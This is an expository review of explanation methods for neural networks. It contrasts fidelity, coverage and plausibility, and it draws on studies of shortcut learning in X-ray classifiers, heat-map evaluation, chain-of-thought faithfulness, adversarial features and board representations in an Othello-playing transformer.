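# Fidelity and coverage of model explanations: what a network uses and what people expect it to use

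## Networks, features and the kinds of explanation

An explanation of a neural network is any statement, map, rule list, diagram or simpler model that someone offers to account for why the network produced its output. Some explanations make false claims about how the network works, while others make only true claims but leave out something the output depends on. Fidelity is how true an explanation's claims are, and coverage is how much of the network's behaviour or workings they account for.

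Fidelity and coverage both matter because people act on explanations. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a clinician who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer who uses the explanation of a wrong prediction to find and fix its cause. It also cites US law, which requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. If a network made the decision and the stated reasons are false, the applicant may spend a year paying off a debt that didn't affect it.

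### How training settles on features

A neural network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. In an image classifier, the inputs are pixel values and the outputs are scores, one for each possible label. A network's outputs also depend on its weights, which are adjustable numbers, often millions or billions of them. A training program sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on correctly labeled examples, measuring the error, and shifting each weight a little to reduce it.

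The people who build a network choose its training examples, measure of error and architecture (the arrangement of its arithmetical steps), but not its features. A feature is a property of the input, or a pattern in the network's internal activity, that the output may depend on. Any property that correlates with the label in the training examples helps to lower the error, even if it has nothing to do with the task. If nearly all the cows in a set of photographs stand on grass, a network that detects grass will score well at identifying cows.

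An experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, shows how little control builders have over which rule a network learns. They trained a three-layer network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could separate them: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or position. A person would use shape, but the network used position, and its accuracy fell to that of random guessing when the experimenters moved the objects to other corners.

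The ordinary test would not have revealed this. Researchers usually hold back some of the collected examples and test the network on those, but the held-back examples have the same regularities as the training examples, so all three rules pass. The result also depended on the architecture. The network in the experiment was fully connected, which means that every pixel has its own separate weights. Geirhos and his co-authors note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have learned the same rule.

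Whether a network uses a feature depends only partly on how well the feature predicts the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes this predictivity from availability, which is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. The researchers built artificial datasets with two features and controlled the predictivity and availability of each independently. They measured how much models over-relied on the more available feature at the expense of the more predictive one, and concluded that a tendency to use such shortcuts is probably fundamental to deep nonlinear networks.

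A spurious signal is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Nobody can tell a spurious signal from a sound one by the network's training error alone. The difference shows on inputs where the two signals predict different labels. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) calls these inputs conflicting samples and uses them to measure a model's mistaken reliance on one feature over another.

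### Internal activity

A network computes its output in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. These intermediate numbers are the network's internal activity. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activity changes with the input. The network's mechanism is the whole computation that turns an input into an output.

In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token has its own running list of numbers. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the work of one layer, in simplified form, as a sum:

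activity after the layer = activity before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the activity at each position separately. Both add their results to the same running list, so a researcher can examine what any head reads from the list and writes back to it.

Heads and single neurons are components, the places where computation happens. Zhao warns against confusing them with features. One neuron may respond to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens, so a label on a neuron seldom explains what the network is doing. Researchers often look instead for a direction in the activity. If r is the list of numbers at some point in the network and the direction v is another list of the same length, the strength of the feature is the inner product ⟨v, r⟩,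 found by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The claim that v stands for "this text is in French", for example, is a hypothesis. Researchers test it by intervening, which means deliberately changing the input or the internal activity and observing the effect on the output.

### Kinds of explanation

Explanations of trained networks come in several forms, and their claims differ in kind.

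An attribution gives each part of the input a number that represents its importance to the output. For a refused loan, it might assign −0.4 to the applicant's existing debt, −0.1 to a recent change of address and +0.2 to income. For an image, software usually draws the numbers as a heat map over the picture.

A rationale is a subset of the input presented as the part that mattered, without numerical scores. If a classifier marks a film review as negative, the rationale might be the words "dull and far too long". Many rationales start as attributions, cut down to the few highest-scoring parts. A short list of reasons for a loan refusal can be made this way.

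A surrogate is a simpler, readable model trained to imitate the network. It may imitate the network on all inputs, as with a list of rules such as "if debt exceeds half of income, refuse; otherwise, if the applicant has missed a payment, refuse; otherwise approve". It may also imitate the network only near one input. The best-known local method is LIME. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review of the medical literature, gives its formula. LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L is the mismatch between the predictions of g and those of the network f, π defines the neighbourhood of the input, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

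A concept score measures how much a network's output depends on a concept, which is a property that people have a name for, such as "striped" or "indoors". The researcher finds the pattern of internal activity that goes with the concept, usually from example pictures. The score might then show that strengthening the "striped" pattern raises the network's output for "zebra" on most zebra photographs.

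A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out one behaviour. Zhao's example is the induction circuit in language models. When a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, one part of the circuit matches the second "Ada" to the first, and another copies the word that followed the first, so the model predicts "Lovelace". Claiming that these parts form a circuit amounts to predicting what will happen if somebody removes or replaces them, so the researcher has to specify an intervention.

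A feature dictionary is a learned list of directions in a network's internal activity. It usually comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second, small network trained to rebuild the activity from a few directions at a time. The autoencoder approximates the activity a as a ≈ Dz + b, where the columns of D are the directions, z gives each direction's strength, which is usually zero, and b is a constant. The dictionary normally has many more directions than there are numbers in the activity. For example, one entry might be active whenever a text refers to a programming language, and adding its direction to the activity might make the model continue in code.

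Finally, a language model can explain its answer in words, either by reasoning before the answer (a chain of thought) or by justifying it afterwards. If someone asks whether a train that leaves at 14:10 and takes 95 minutes will arrive by 16:00, the model may write that the train arrives at 15:45 and then answer yes. The same network generates both the explanation and the answer. Although the explanation reads like a record of the computation, whether it describes the mechanism is an open question in each case.

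Research and practice favour different items on this list. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model's answers to yes-or-no questions to classify 617 papers on explanation from three large machine-learning conferences of 2023 and 2024. They classed 31% as work on concepts, including sparse autoencoders, and 18% as work on attributions. They also asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project of their own, and 70.6% reported using attributions, by 16 different techniques. The gap is wide, though the sample is small and people who like explanation methods may have been more likely to answer. As reasons for their choice of method, 52.9% of respondents cited ease of implementation or good documentation, and 29.4% cited rigorous research backing.

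### Four properties and their names

Four terms are easy to run together, and each needs a fixed meaning.

- Fidelity is the degree to which an explanation's claims about the mechanism are true.
- Coverage is the share of some stated whole, such as all the features a model uses, for which an explanation accounts.
- Plausibility is how convincing or reasonable an explanation seems to people, and by itself it is no evidence of fidelity.
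- Output agreement is the share of inputs on which an explanation correctly predicts the model's output.

Researchers do not always use these terms with the meanings given here. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected the mathematical definitions in use and found papers that used the same name for different quantities or different names for the same quantity. "Faithfulness" is the most common synonym for fidelity. Shanklin and colleagues observe that some authors also call it "completeness", although that word more naturally suggests coverage. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* describes fidelity as how well an explanation approximates the model's predictions. This is close to output agreement, since the term L in LIME's formula compares only predictions, not how the network arrived at them.

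"Coverage" also has different meanings. For Zhao it means that an explanation still holds beyond the examples on which someone found it. For Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 362 publications on evaluation metrics in *Unifying VXAI*, it means that a method can supply some explanation for every input. They include how much of the model's reasoning an explanation captures under fidelity, because they argue that correctness and completeness are too closely interwoven in practice to measure separately. Their view has some merit, since an explanation with a large gap does mislead. But in their own example, a heat map marks only one of several relevant features, so everything it marks is correct and its only fault is what it omits. Repairing that explanation requires finding the missing features, and correcting the one already marked will not help.

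### An X-ray classifier

Geirhos and colleagues describe a real case in which a network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example by a metal token that appeared on the scan. Because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, the network could guess fairly well from the hospital alone.

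The following classifier is invented, on the same pattern, and simple enough to check by hand. It takes two features from an X-ray image. L is 1 if the image shows a lesion (a patch of damaged tissue) and 0 if it does not. T is 1 if the image carries a certain hospital's tag and 0 if it does not. The classifier computes the score

s = L + 3T

and reports disease when s exceeds 2. The images in the data divide as follows.

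| Lesion (L) | Hospital tag (T) | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 47.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 47.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 0 | 1 | 2.5% |

Half of all images therefore show a lesion and half carry the tag, and the two agree in 95% of cases. The formula is the entire mechanism, so anyone can check an explanation of this classifier against it, which is seldom possible with a trained network. Doctors expect the classifier to use the lesion, the sign they would look for themselves. Its decision follows the tag instead, because a tag alone raises the score above 2 and a lesion alone does not. This would be visible only in the 5% of images that have one without the other.

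## A convincing explanation and a correct one

Suppose the invented X-ray classifier reports disease on an image with both a lesion and a hospital tag, and a heat map highlights only the lesion. A doctor would find the map convincing because she would have pointed to the lesion herself. But the classifier's decision depended mostly on the tag. Erasing the lesion lowers the score from 4 to 3, and the classifier still reports disease. Erasing only the tag lowers the score to 1 and reverses the decision.

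Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers were confusing plausibility with fidelity, which they call faithfulness. One of their examples is a program trained on human-written justifications to write a justification for each of a model's decisions. This training pushes its output towards human justifications but doesn't guarantee that the text matches what the model did. They also describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but false explanation may be the worst case for her.

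Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who understood the model that well would not need the explanation. Nor does an explanation have to be faithful to help people do a task better. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model only when the highlights looked sensible, and would perform better, even though the highlights would not show which words the model had used.

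### Three assumptions behind the tests

Because human judgement is excluded, researchers need other evidence of fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg found that the existing tests rested on three assumptions, which they described but did not endorse.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions, and a surrogate is unfaithful if its decisions differ from the network's. This justifies using output agreement as a test. But the assumption can easily fail. A classifier that uses only the tag makes the same decisions as the one with the score L + 3T, which also uses the lesion.

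Under the prediction assumption, a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation method then fails if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. Researchers test this by changing an input slightly and checking that the explanation stays the same. But the true explanations can differ even when the inputs are nearly identical. The loan rules first refuse applicants whose debt is above half of their income, then refuse those who have missed a payment. If two similar applicants have each missed a payment and have debts of 51% and 49% of income, the first rule refuses the applicant at 51% and the second refuses the applicant at 49%.

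The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Heat maps rely on this assumption, as do tests that erase the highest-scoring parts and measure how the output changes. It holds for the score L + 3T, where each feature adds a fixed amount, but not for a film review with the phrase "not bad", where the effect of each word depends on the other.

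Researchers mostly used these assumptions to show by counterexample that some method was unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this unproductive because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information, which means the two will always differ on some input. They proposed measuring degrees of faithfulness for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. A method might be faithful enough for judging film reviews but not for answering questions. They left the formula for such a measure as an open problem.

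### The argument from expert agreement

People who accept a heat map because it looks right are relying on an argument, usually without stating it:

1. The explanation marks the lesion.
2. An expert would also mark the lesion.
3. The network relies on the features that an expert relies on.
4. Therefore, the explanation marks what the network relies on.

Anyone can check the first two premises by looking. The conclusion also depends on the third, that the network uses the features an expert would use, and the explanation was supposed to help find out whether that is true. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) points out that scoring explanations against human annotations takes this premise for granted. It calls the premise erroneous, citing work on networks that exploit accidental regularities in their data. Some networks do use the features an expert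 would use, but it is a mistake to assume this of a network nobody has checked.

If the invented classifier's formula is changed to s = 3L + T, with the same threshold of 2, the lesion decides every case. The same heat map, which highlights the lesion, is true of this classifier and false of the original, but an expert would rate it equally highly for both. This happens because, as *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) explains, people compare the explanation with knowledge that is independent of the model. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) adds that visual inspection can't distinguish an explanation that depends on the model from one that only traces the edges in the picture.

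The same reasoning can lead people to reject a true explanation. If a heat map of the original classifier highlights the tag in the corner, a doctor may conclude that the heat-map software is broken, even though the map is accurate and the classifier is at fault. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) cites an observation by Gilpin and co-authors that an unreasonable-looking explanation can come from a fault in either the model or the explanation method. Because the explanation's appearance doesn't show which is at fault, anyone who discards odd explanations will also tend to discard those that would have exposed a spurious signal.

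### Scoring explanations against human annotation

Several measures quantify how well an explanation agrees with a person's annotation of the input, such as an outline of a lesion. They usually keep only the attribution's highest-scoring pixels. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2022) defines three such measures. The pointing game, an older measure, uses only the single highest-scoring pixel. Suppose an expert outlines 100 pixels, the heat map marks 80, and 60 of these lie inside the outline.

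| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection over union | pixels in both ÷ pixels in either | 60 ÷ 120 = 0.50 |
| Ground truth coverage | pixels in both ÷ pixels the expert outlined | 60 ÷ 100 = 0.60 |
| Saliency coverage | pixels in both ÷ pixels the map marked | 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75 |
| Pointing game | 1 if the highest-scoring pixel is inside the outline, otherwise 0 | 1 or 0 |

Both coverage scores compare the map only with the expert's outline, so neither measures the coverage of an explanation, despite their names. A map of the original X-ray classifier could score a perfect 1 on all four measures even if it left out the tag.

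In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan average such scores over a whole dataset to judge the network. In one experiment they added a coloured square to the corner of pictures of handwritten digits. They trained one network with colours that matched the digits and another with random colours. Both classified more than 98% of test pictures correctly when the colours matched. The most important pixel lay on the digit in 69.9% of cases for the network trained with random colours, but in only 4.8% for the network trained with matching colours. For that second network, it lay in the square in 93.7% of cases.

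A separate test proved that the scores were right about the second network. Bang and colleagues tested the network on pictures with random colours, and its accuracy fell to 46.1%. Without that test, a low score could equally have meant that the heat maps were wrong.

Scores also depend heavily on how the researcher makes the map. Across 195 image classifiers, intersection over union ranged from 0 to 0.2 with one attribution method. With another, applied to the 150 of them with convolutional layers, it ranged from 0.1 to 0.6. And a network can use the right object for a bad reason, for instance by recognising apples only by their redness.

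Human annotation is also ambiguous. Bang and colleagues trained three networks in the same way to recognise smiles, and all three reached 92% or 93% accuracy. The most important pixel lay on the mouth in 84% of cases for one network, 39% for another and 0.2% for the third, which mostly used the nose. People can recognise a smile from several parts of a face, so comparing the networks with an annotation of the mouth alone would have penalised the third for using a feature that people might also use.

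If the explanation is faithful, these measures show how far the network agrees with people, which is worth knowing before a hospital buys the network. They cannot establish that it is faithful. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the fidelity of the underlying attributions "an orthogonal issue".

The gap widens when developers train for the score. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) built pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three spurious signals: a coloured patch, a matching type of background or a colour cast over the whole image. Training objectives that pushed the network's attributions towards the garment's outline raised the share of importance inside it by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they raised average accuracy on pictures with random signals by at most 1.6 points. Training the network on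 the garment with everything else masked out improved accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points on average, with the clearest gains where masking could remove the signal.

### The case against plausibility, and the replies

Plausibility is nevertheless a popular criterion. In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), Jin and colleagues cite a review of papers that proposed new explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 68 used plausibility, more than any of the review's other eleven criteria. Jin and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using plausibility to select or train explanation methods, and most of their argument applies even to methods that are already reasonably faithful.

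Jin and colleagues worry most about misleading explanations, which they define as plausible explanations for wrong predictions. If a researcher keeps the network fixed and picks the method with the most plausible explanations, the explanations for wrong predictions become more convincing along with those for right ones. Across 16 methods tested on brain-tumour scans, those with higher average plausibility also produced more misleading explanations. Part of that correlation is built in, since an explanation has to be plausible to count as misleading. The comparison also mixes methods of different fidelity, a limitation they acknowledge. But it does show that wrong predictions also received plausible explanations.

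People also seem more likely to accept an AI's suggestion when they find its explanation plausible. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons each graded tumours on 25 scans, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion and a heat map. They rated how well the heat map matched their own judgement, from 0 to 10. The average rating was 6.45 when the surgeon's final decision agreed with the AI and 3.82 when it didn't. The difference is large, but some surgeons would have agreed with the AI anyway, and the study couldn't separate them from those who were persuaded by the map.

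Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases and a doctor working alone is right in 80%, and she either accepts the AI's suggestion or uses her own judgement. If its explanations lead her to accept half the suggestions, regardless of whether they are correct, the pair is right 85% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone. Jin and colleagues prove that when plausibility is independent of correctness, the pair can never be more accurate than the better of the two. If the explanations instead led her to accept 95% of the correct suggestions and 30% of the wrong ones, the pair would be right 94.7% of the time, assuming her own judgement is equally accurate on all cases. Jin and colleagues would therefore keep plausibility as a signal and check whether it is higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones.

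One argument for valuing plausibility is that people have to be able to use an explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues kept plausibility as a criterion in their review of evaluation metrics because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) goes further and suggests that users may be better served by explanations that fit their context than by exhaustive detail about the algorithm. In its study of care, participants wanted concrete examples and never asked how the algorithm worked. The paper concedes that tailoring explanations in this way risks producing invented ones. The inference also has a gap, because people with no interest in the algorithm may still be harmed by a false reason. For example, a rejected loan applicant might pay off the wrong debt.

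There is better evidence that fidelity alone is not enough. Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people and showed them examples of an image classifier's decisions, with or without attributions, then had them predict its decisions on new images without attributions. They scored each method by dividing the accuracy of people who had seen its attributions by the accuracy of people who had seen none, so a score above 1 meant the method helped. For a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, the six methods scored between 1.06 and 1.34. On a set of everyday photographs, half of which the classifier had got wrong, none scored above 1.00. The standard measures of faithfulness did not predict which methods would help.

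This supports requiring that people understand explanations, which is different from requiring that they find them reasonable. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a classifier recognises a bee by the flowers around it, and the explanation is a heat map with a text label that names the flowers. People can see from this what the classifier did, even though they wouldn't consider flowers a good way to identify a bee.

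### True highlights that readers misread

Jacovi and Goldberg came to think that faithfulness was too weak a requirement. Their 2020 paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, examined text classifiers in which a selector picks out some words and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful rationale because the predictor provably received nothing else.

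Even so, the rationale can mislead. The selector might highlight words near the beginning of positive reviews and near the end of negative ones, and the predictor could then infer the label from their position and ignore the words themselves. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. To test whether this could happen in practice, they trained a separate network to predict a model's decision from the pattern of highlighting, with the words removed. For one published model, it was correct on 69.1% of film reviews, where chance was 50%, and on 41.4% of news articles, where chance was 25%. The pattern therefore carried information about the decision, though, as they say, this doesn't prove that the predictor used it.

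The second case is a review of a film about the history of Iran, in which the reviewer is disappointed that the film was so short. Suppose the word "Iran" drives the negative classification, and changing it to "Hawaii" would make the classification positive. The selector, trained to imitate human rationales, passes only "disappointed" to the predictor. The highlight accurately shows what the predictor received, but a reader will naturally take it to mean that "disappointed" was the reason for the classification, which is false.

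A highlight doesn't come with a stated claim, so readers may take it to mean that the marked words contain everything that informed the decision, or that they are evidence for a decision already made. Jacovi and Goldberg listed several such readings and argued that the two-part design guarantees none of them. They call an explanation aligned when the claim people read into it is also true of the model. To get closer to this, they proposed that the model instead predict from the full text first, then select a highlight as evidence and verify it.

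This means that a test of fidelity needs to begin with a claim in words. For the same highlight, "these were the only words the predictor received" can be true while "these words caused the classification" is false. Plausibility is still not a goal, in their view, because the reader wants to understand the decision, and an explanation designed to persuade her serves a different purpose.

An explanation needs to make a claim that people can read, as an extreme case from *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) shows. In a natural language autoencoder, one model turns a network's internal activity into text and another rebuilds the activity from that text. The two models could end up using a code of nonsense words. The rebuilding would still succeed, so the text would carry information about the network, but people could not learn anything from it.

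### Whether people can tell

As *State over Tokens* (2025) points out, a language model's chain of thought convinces readers by giving valid steps to the answer, whether or not the model used those steps. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which sentence of such a text influenced a later one. They took solutions to school maths problems by two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, deleted one sentence at a time and had the model generate a later sentence again. They counted the deleted sentence as influential if the later sentence's meaning changed. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions, each asking which of four candidate sentences was influential. They could also see how the later sentence would change.

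Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Nobody scored above 48%, and neither a technical background nor more time on a question made a significant difference. On half the questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer, and that answer was right only about 40% of the time. Participants were right 37.8% of the time on text from DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% of the time on text from Qwen-3.

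This result needs careful interpretation because deletion measures a particular kind of influence. In one question, the later sentence states that each sprint is 60 metres. The correct answer was a sentence about breaking the problem down step by step. Deleting the more obvious candidate, an earlier sentence that gives the distance, had no effect, presumably because the original problem also gives it. Many participants may have reasonably looked for the source of the information. Still, they could not predict the effect of deletion even though Levy and colleagues had told them that this was exactly what to predict.

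According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), Palta et al. (2026) and Fan et al. (2026) found that people often find a language model's explanation of its own answer persuasive even when the answer is wrong. Failing to detect a wrong answer is related to failing to detect a false explanation, but they are different, because a model can reach a wrong answer and accurately describe how it got there.

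People's explanations of their own decisions can also be convincing without being correct. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites psychological research in which experimenters secretly switched the outcome of participants' choices, and the participants gave convincing reasons for choices they hadn't made. The lesion an expert outlines may therefore be a good reason for her diagnosis but not what led her to it.

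## Features and methods that people did not expect

The argument from expert agreement assumes that a network relies on the features an expert would use. Researchers have found networks for which this is false, for different reasons. Some networks use a visible feature that nobody thought to check, and others use patterns that people can't see or wouldn't accept as evidence. A network may also track exactly what people expected but represent it differently, or solve a familiar task by an unfamiliar method. The reason affects how hard the network is to explain, because adding a missing item to a list of concepts is easier than describing something that has no name.

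### A visible feature that nobody thought to check

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Radiologists look for it in the lungs, so it was natural to expect the networks to do the same. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way on similar data. The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays taken from scientific papers and websites, and the negative images came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two collections therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

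The networks did well on held-out images from these collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. DeGrave and colleagues tried simpler networks and stricter labels, but the gap remained. The best remaining explanation was that the networks used features peculiar to the collections, but these tests didn't identify those features.

Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the edges of the image and the markers that show the patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image and measured the change in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the network's estimated probability of COVID-19. The log-odds fell by 5.63 for the positive image, which divided the estimated odds by about 280, and rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplied them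 by about a million.

As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Judging by their p-values, none of these swaps lowered the positive image's score by more, and only four raised the negative image's score by more. The researchers also moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, which raised the log-odds by 6.57.

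These figures come from individual images, so they show that a marker can have a very large effect, but not how often it determines a diagnosis. The drop in performance at new hospitals is better evidence of how much the networks relied on irrelevant features. It may understate that reliance, because a patient's position and sex can also be detected at other hospitals, and some of the remaining performance may have depended on them. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance.

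This also happens outside COVID-19. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, cite a cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which appear in photographs when a dermatologist already suspects cancer. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, the problem isn't limited to particular network architectures, and more data doesn't necessarily help.

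People have words for markers, shoulders and rulers. But if a researcher measures a network's dependence only on a list of lung concepts, the results can't include the marker, even when every score is correct. Adding "marker" to the list would fix this, but somebody has to notice the marker first. Heat maps helped here because they can highlight any region of the image, including one that nobody has thought about.

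### Patterns that people cannot see or would not count as evidence

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a network give the wrong answer. In images, the change can be too small for people to notice. Researchers had tended to treat such failures as aberrations. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the changes alter features that really predict the label.

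For a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, they define a feature as a function f that assigns a number to each input x. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the correlation survives the worst small change δ to the input, meaning the average of the minimum of y·f(x + δ) is above zero. A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but a tiny change to each image can destroy or reverse the correlation.

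Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks use such features. They changed each picture in a training set imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier put it in a different class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the pictures looked mislabelled, such as a dog labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

One version assigned each new label at random, and the other based it on the old label, so that all dogs might become cats and all cats might become ships. CIFAR-10 contains small pictures in ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy.

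| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. A network that had learned from the visible shapes would call dogs cats and do worse than guessing on the test. This network got 43.7% right, so it must have learned from the imperceptible changes, and what it learned must also have been present in ordinary pictures of cats. The random version is slightly weaker evidence because the changes could slightly strengthen visible features of the new class, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge.

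Later work has narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful these features are, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary image features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in one set of weights. Fooling a network with a small change therefore doesn't prove that it relies on a hidden predictive feature. The relabelling experiment is better evidence because a second network learned something that worked on new pictures.

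Ilyas and colleagues concluded that explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful while models rely on non-robust features, which is slightly too strong. An explanation could truthfully state that an imperceptible pattern raised the score for "cat" by a certain amount, and people would understand this even though they couldn't picture the pattern. But an explanation that mentions only ears, tails and fur would have to omit the pattern or attribute its effect to something else. Ilyas and colleagues also warn that methods that force explanations to look sensible hide non-robust features, and they argue for training the model differently instead.

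A feature can also be visible and still look like nonsense. Carter and colleagues searched for the smallest set of pixels S for which a network's confidence in its answer stays above a threshold τ:

f(x with every pixel outside S masked) ≥ τ

Researchers masked small CIFAR-10 images one pixel at a time, each time choosing the pixel whose removal reduced the network's confidence least. The remaining pixels were scattered dots, though people would expect them to show part of the object. On average, less than 5% of an image, or about 50 of its 1,024 pixels, was enough for 99% confidence.

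One network classified 92.5% of test pictures correctly, whether it was given the full pictures or only the best 5% of their pixels. With a random 5%, it did no better than guessing. Four people who saw 100 of the pictures with only the best 5% of pixels averaged 19.2% accuracy, compared with roughly 94% for people who see the originals.

On the larger photographs of ImageNet, a network needed an average of 9.1% of the pixels to reach 90% confidence, and these pixels often lay outside the object. For a pizza, they were concentrated on the shape of the plate and the table behind it, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky.

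To check that the pixels contained real patterns in the data, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the 5% pictures alone. These networks classified new 5% pictures with about 92.5% accuracy, against 50.3% for networks trained on random pixels. But Carter and colleagues chose the pixels by their effect on the original network's answer, so the arrangement of the pixels may encode that answer, as the highlights in a Trojan explanation do. A new network could then learn to classify the pictures from the arrangement. They selected pixels for the predicted class instead of the true one, which avoids revealing the right answer when the original network was wrong, but the selection could still reveal it when the network was right. Their finding that the scattered pixels are enough for the original network doesn't depend on this experiment.

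Pixels that were enough for one network to classify a picture were also usually not enough for another. A network was 94.8% accurate on pictures reduced to the 5% of pixels selected for it. A second network, which differed only in its random starting weights, was 25.8% accurate on the same reduced pictures. An explanation of one network can therefore be false of another built and trained the same way.

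Carter and colleagues found that a network trained to resist adversarial changes still relied on similar nonsensical pixels. They argue that a faithful explanation method should report these pixels, however odd they look.

### Familiar content in unfamiliar terms

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. It was given each move as a token for a square, such as A4, but was never given the board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. The error rate was still just 0.02% when they removed from the training data every game that began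 with one particular move out of the four possible openings, so memory alone couldn't explain the model's accuracy.

The network might therefore have been tracking the board. Li and colleagues looked for a representation of the board with probes, which are small models that predict a property from a network's internal activity. They expected the network to represent each square as black, white or empty, as a person looking at the board would. Linear probes, which use only weighted sums of the activity, were wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer, while nonlinear probes had an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

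In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same network but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the current player's point of view, instead of black or white. The results below are from the best layer for each probe.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
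| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The labels matter so much because the players alternate turns. A black disc is "mine" on odd-numbered moves and "yours" on even-numbered ones. To recover the colour, a probe has to combine the disc's owner with whose turn it is, and no weighted sum of those two facts can do that. A nonlinear probe can, but then the probe, not the network, does part of the computation.

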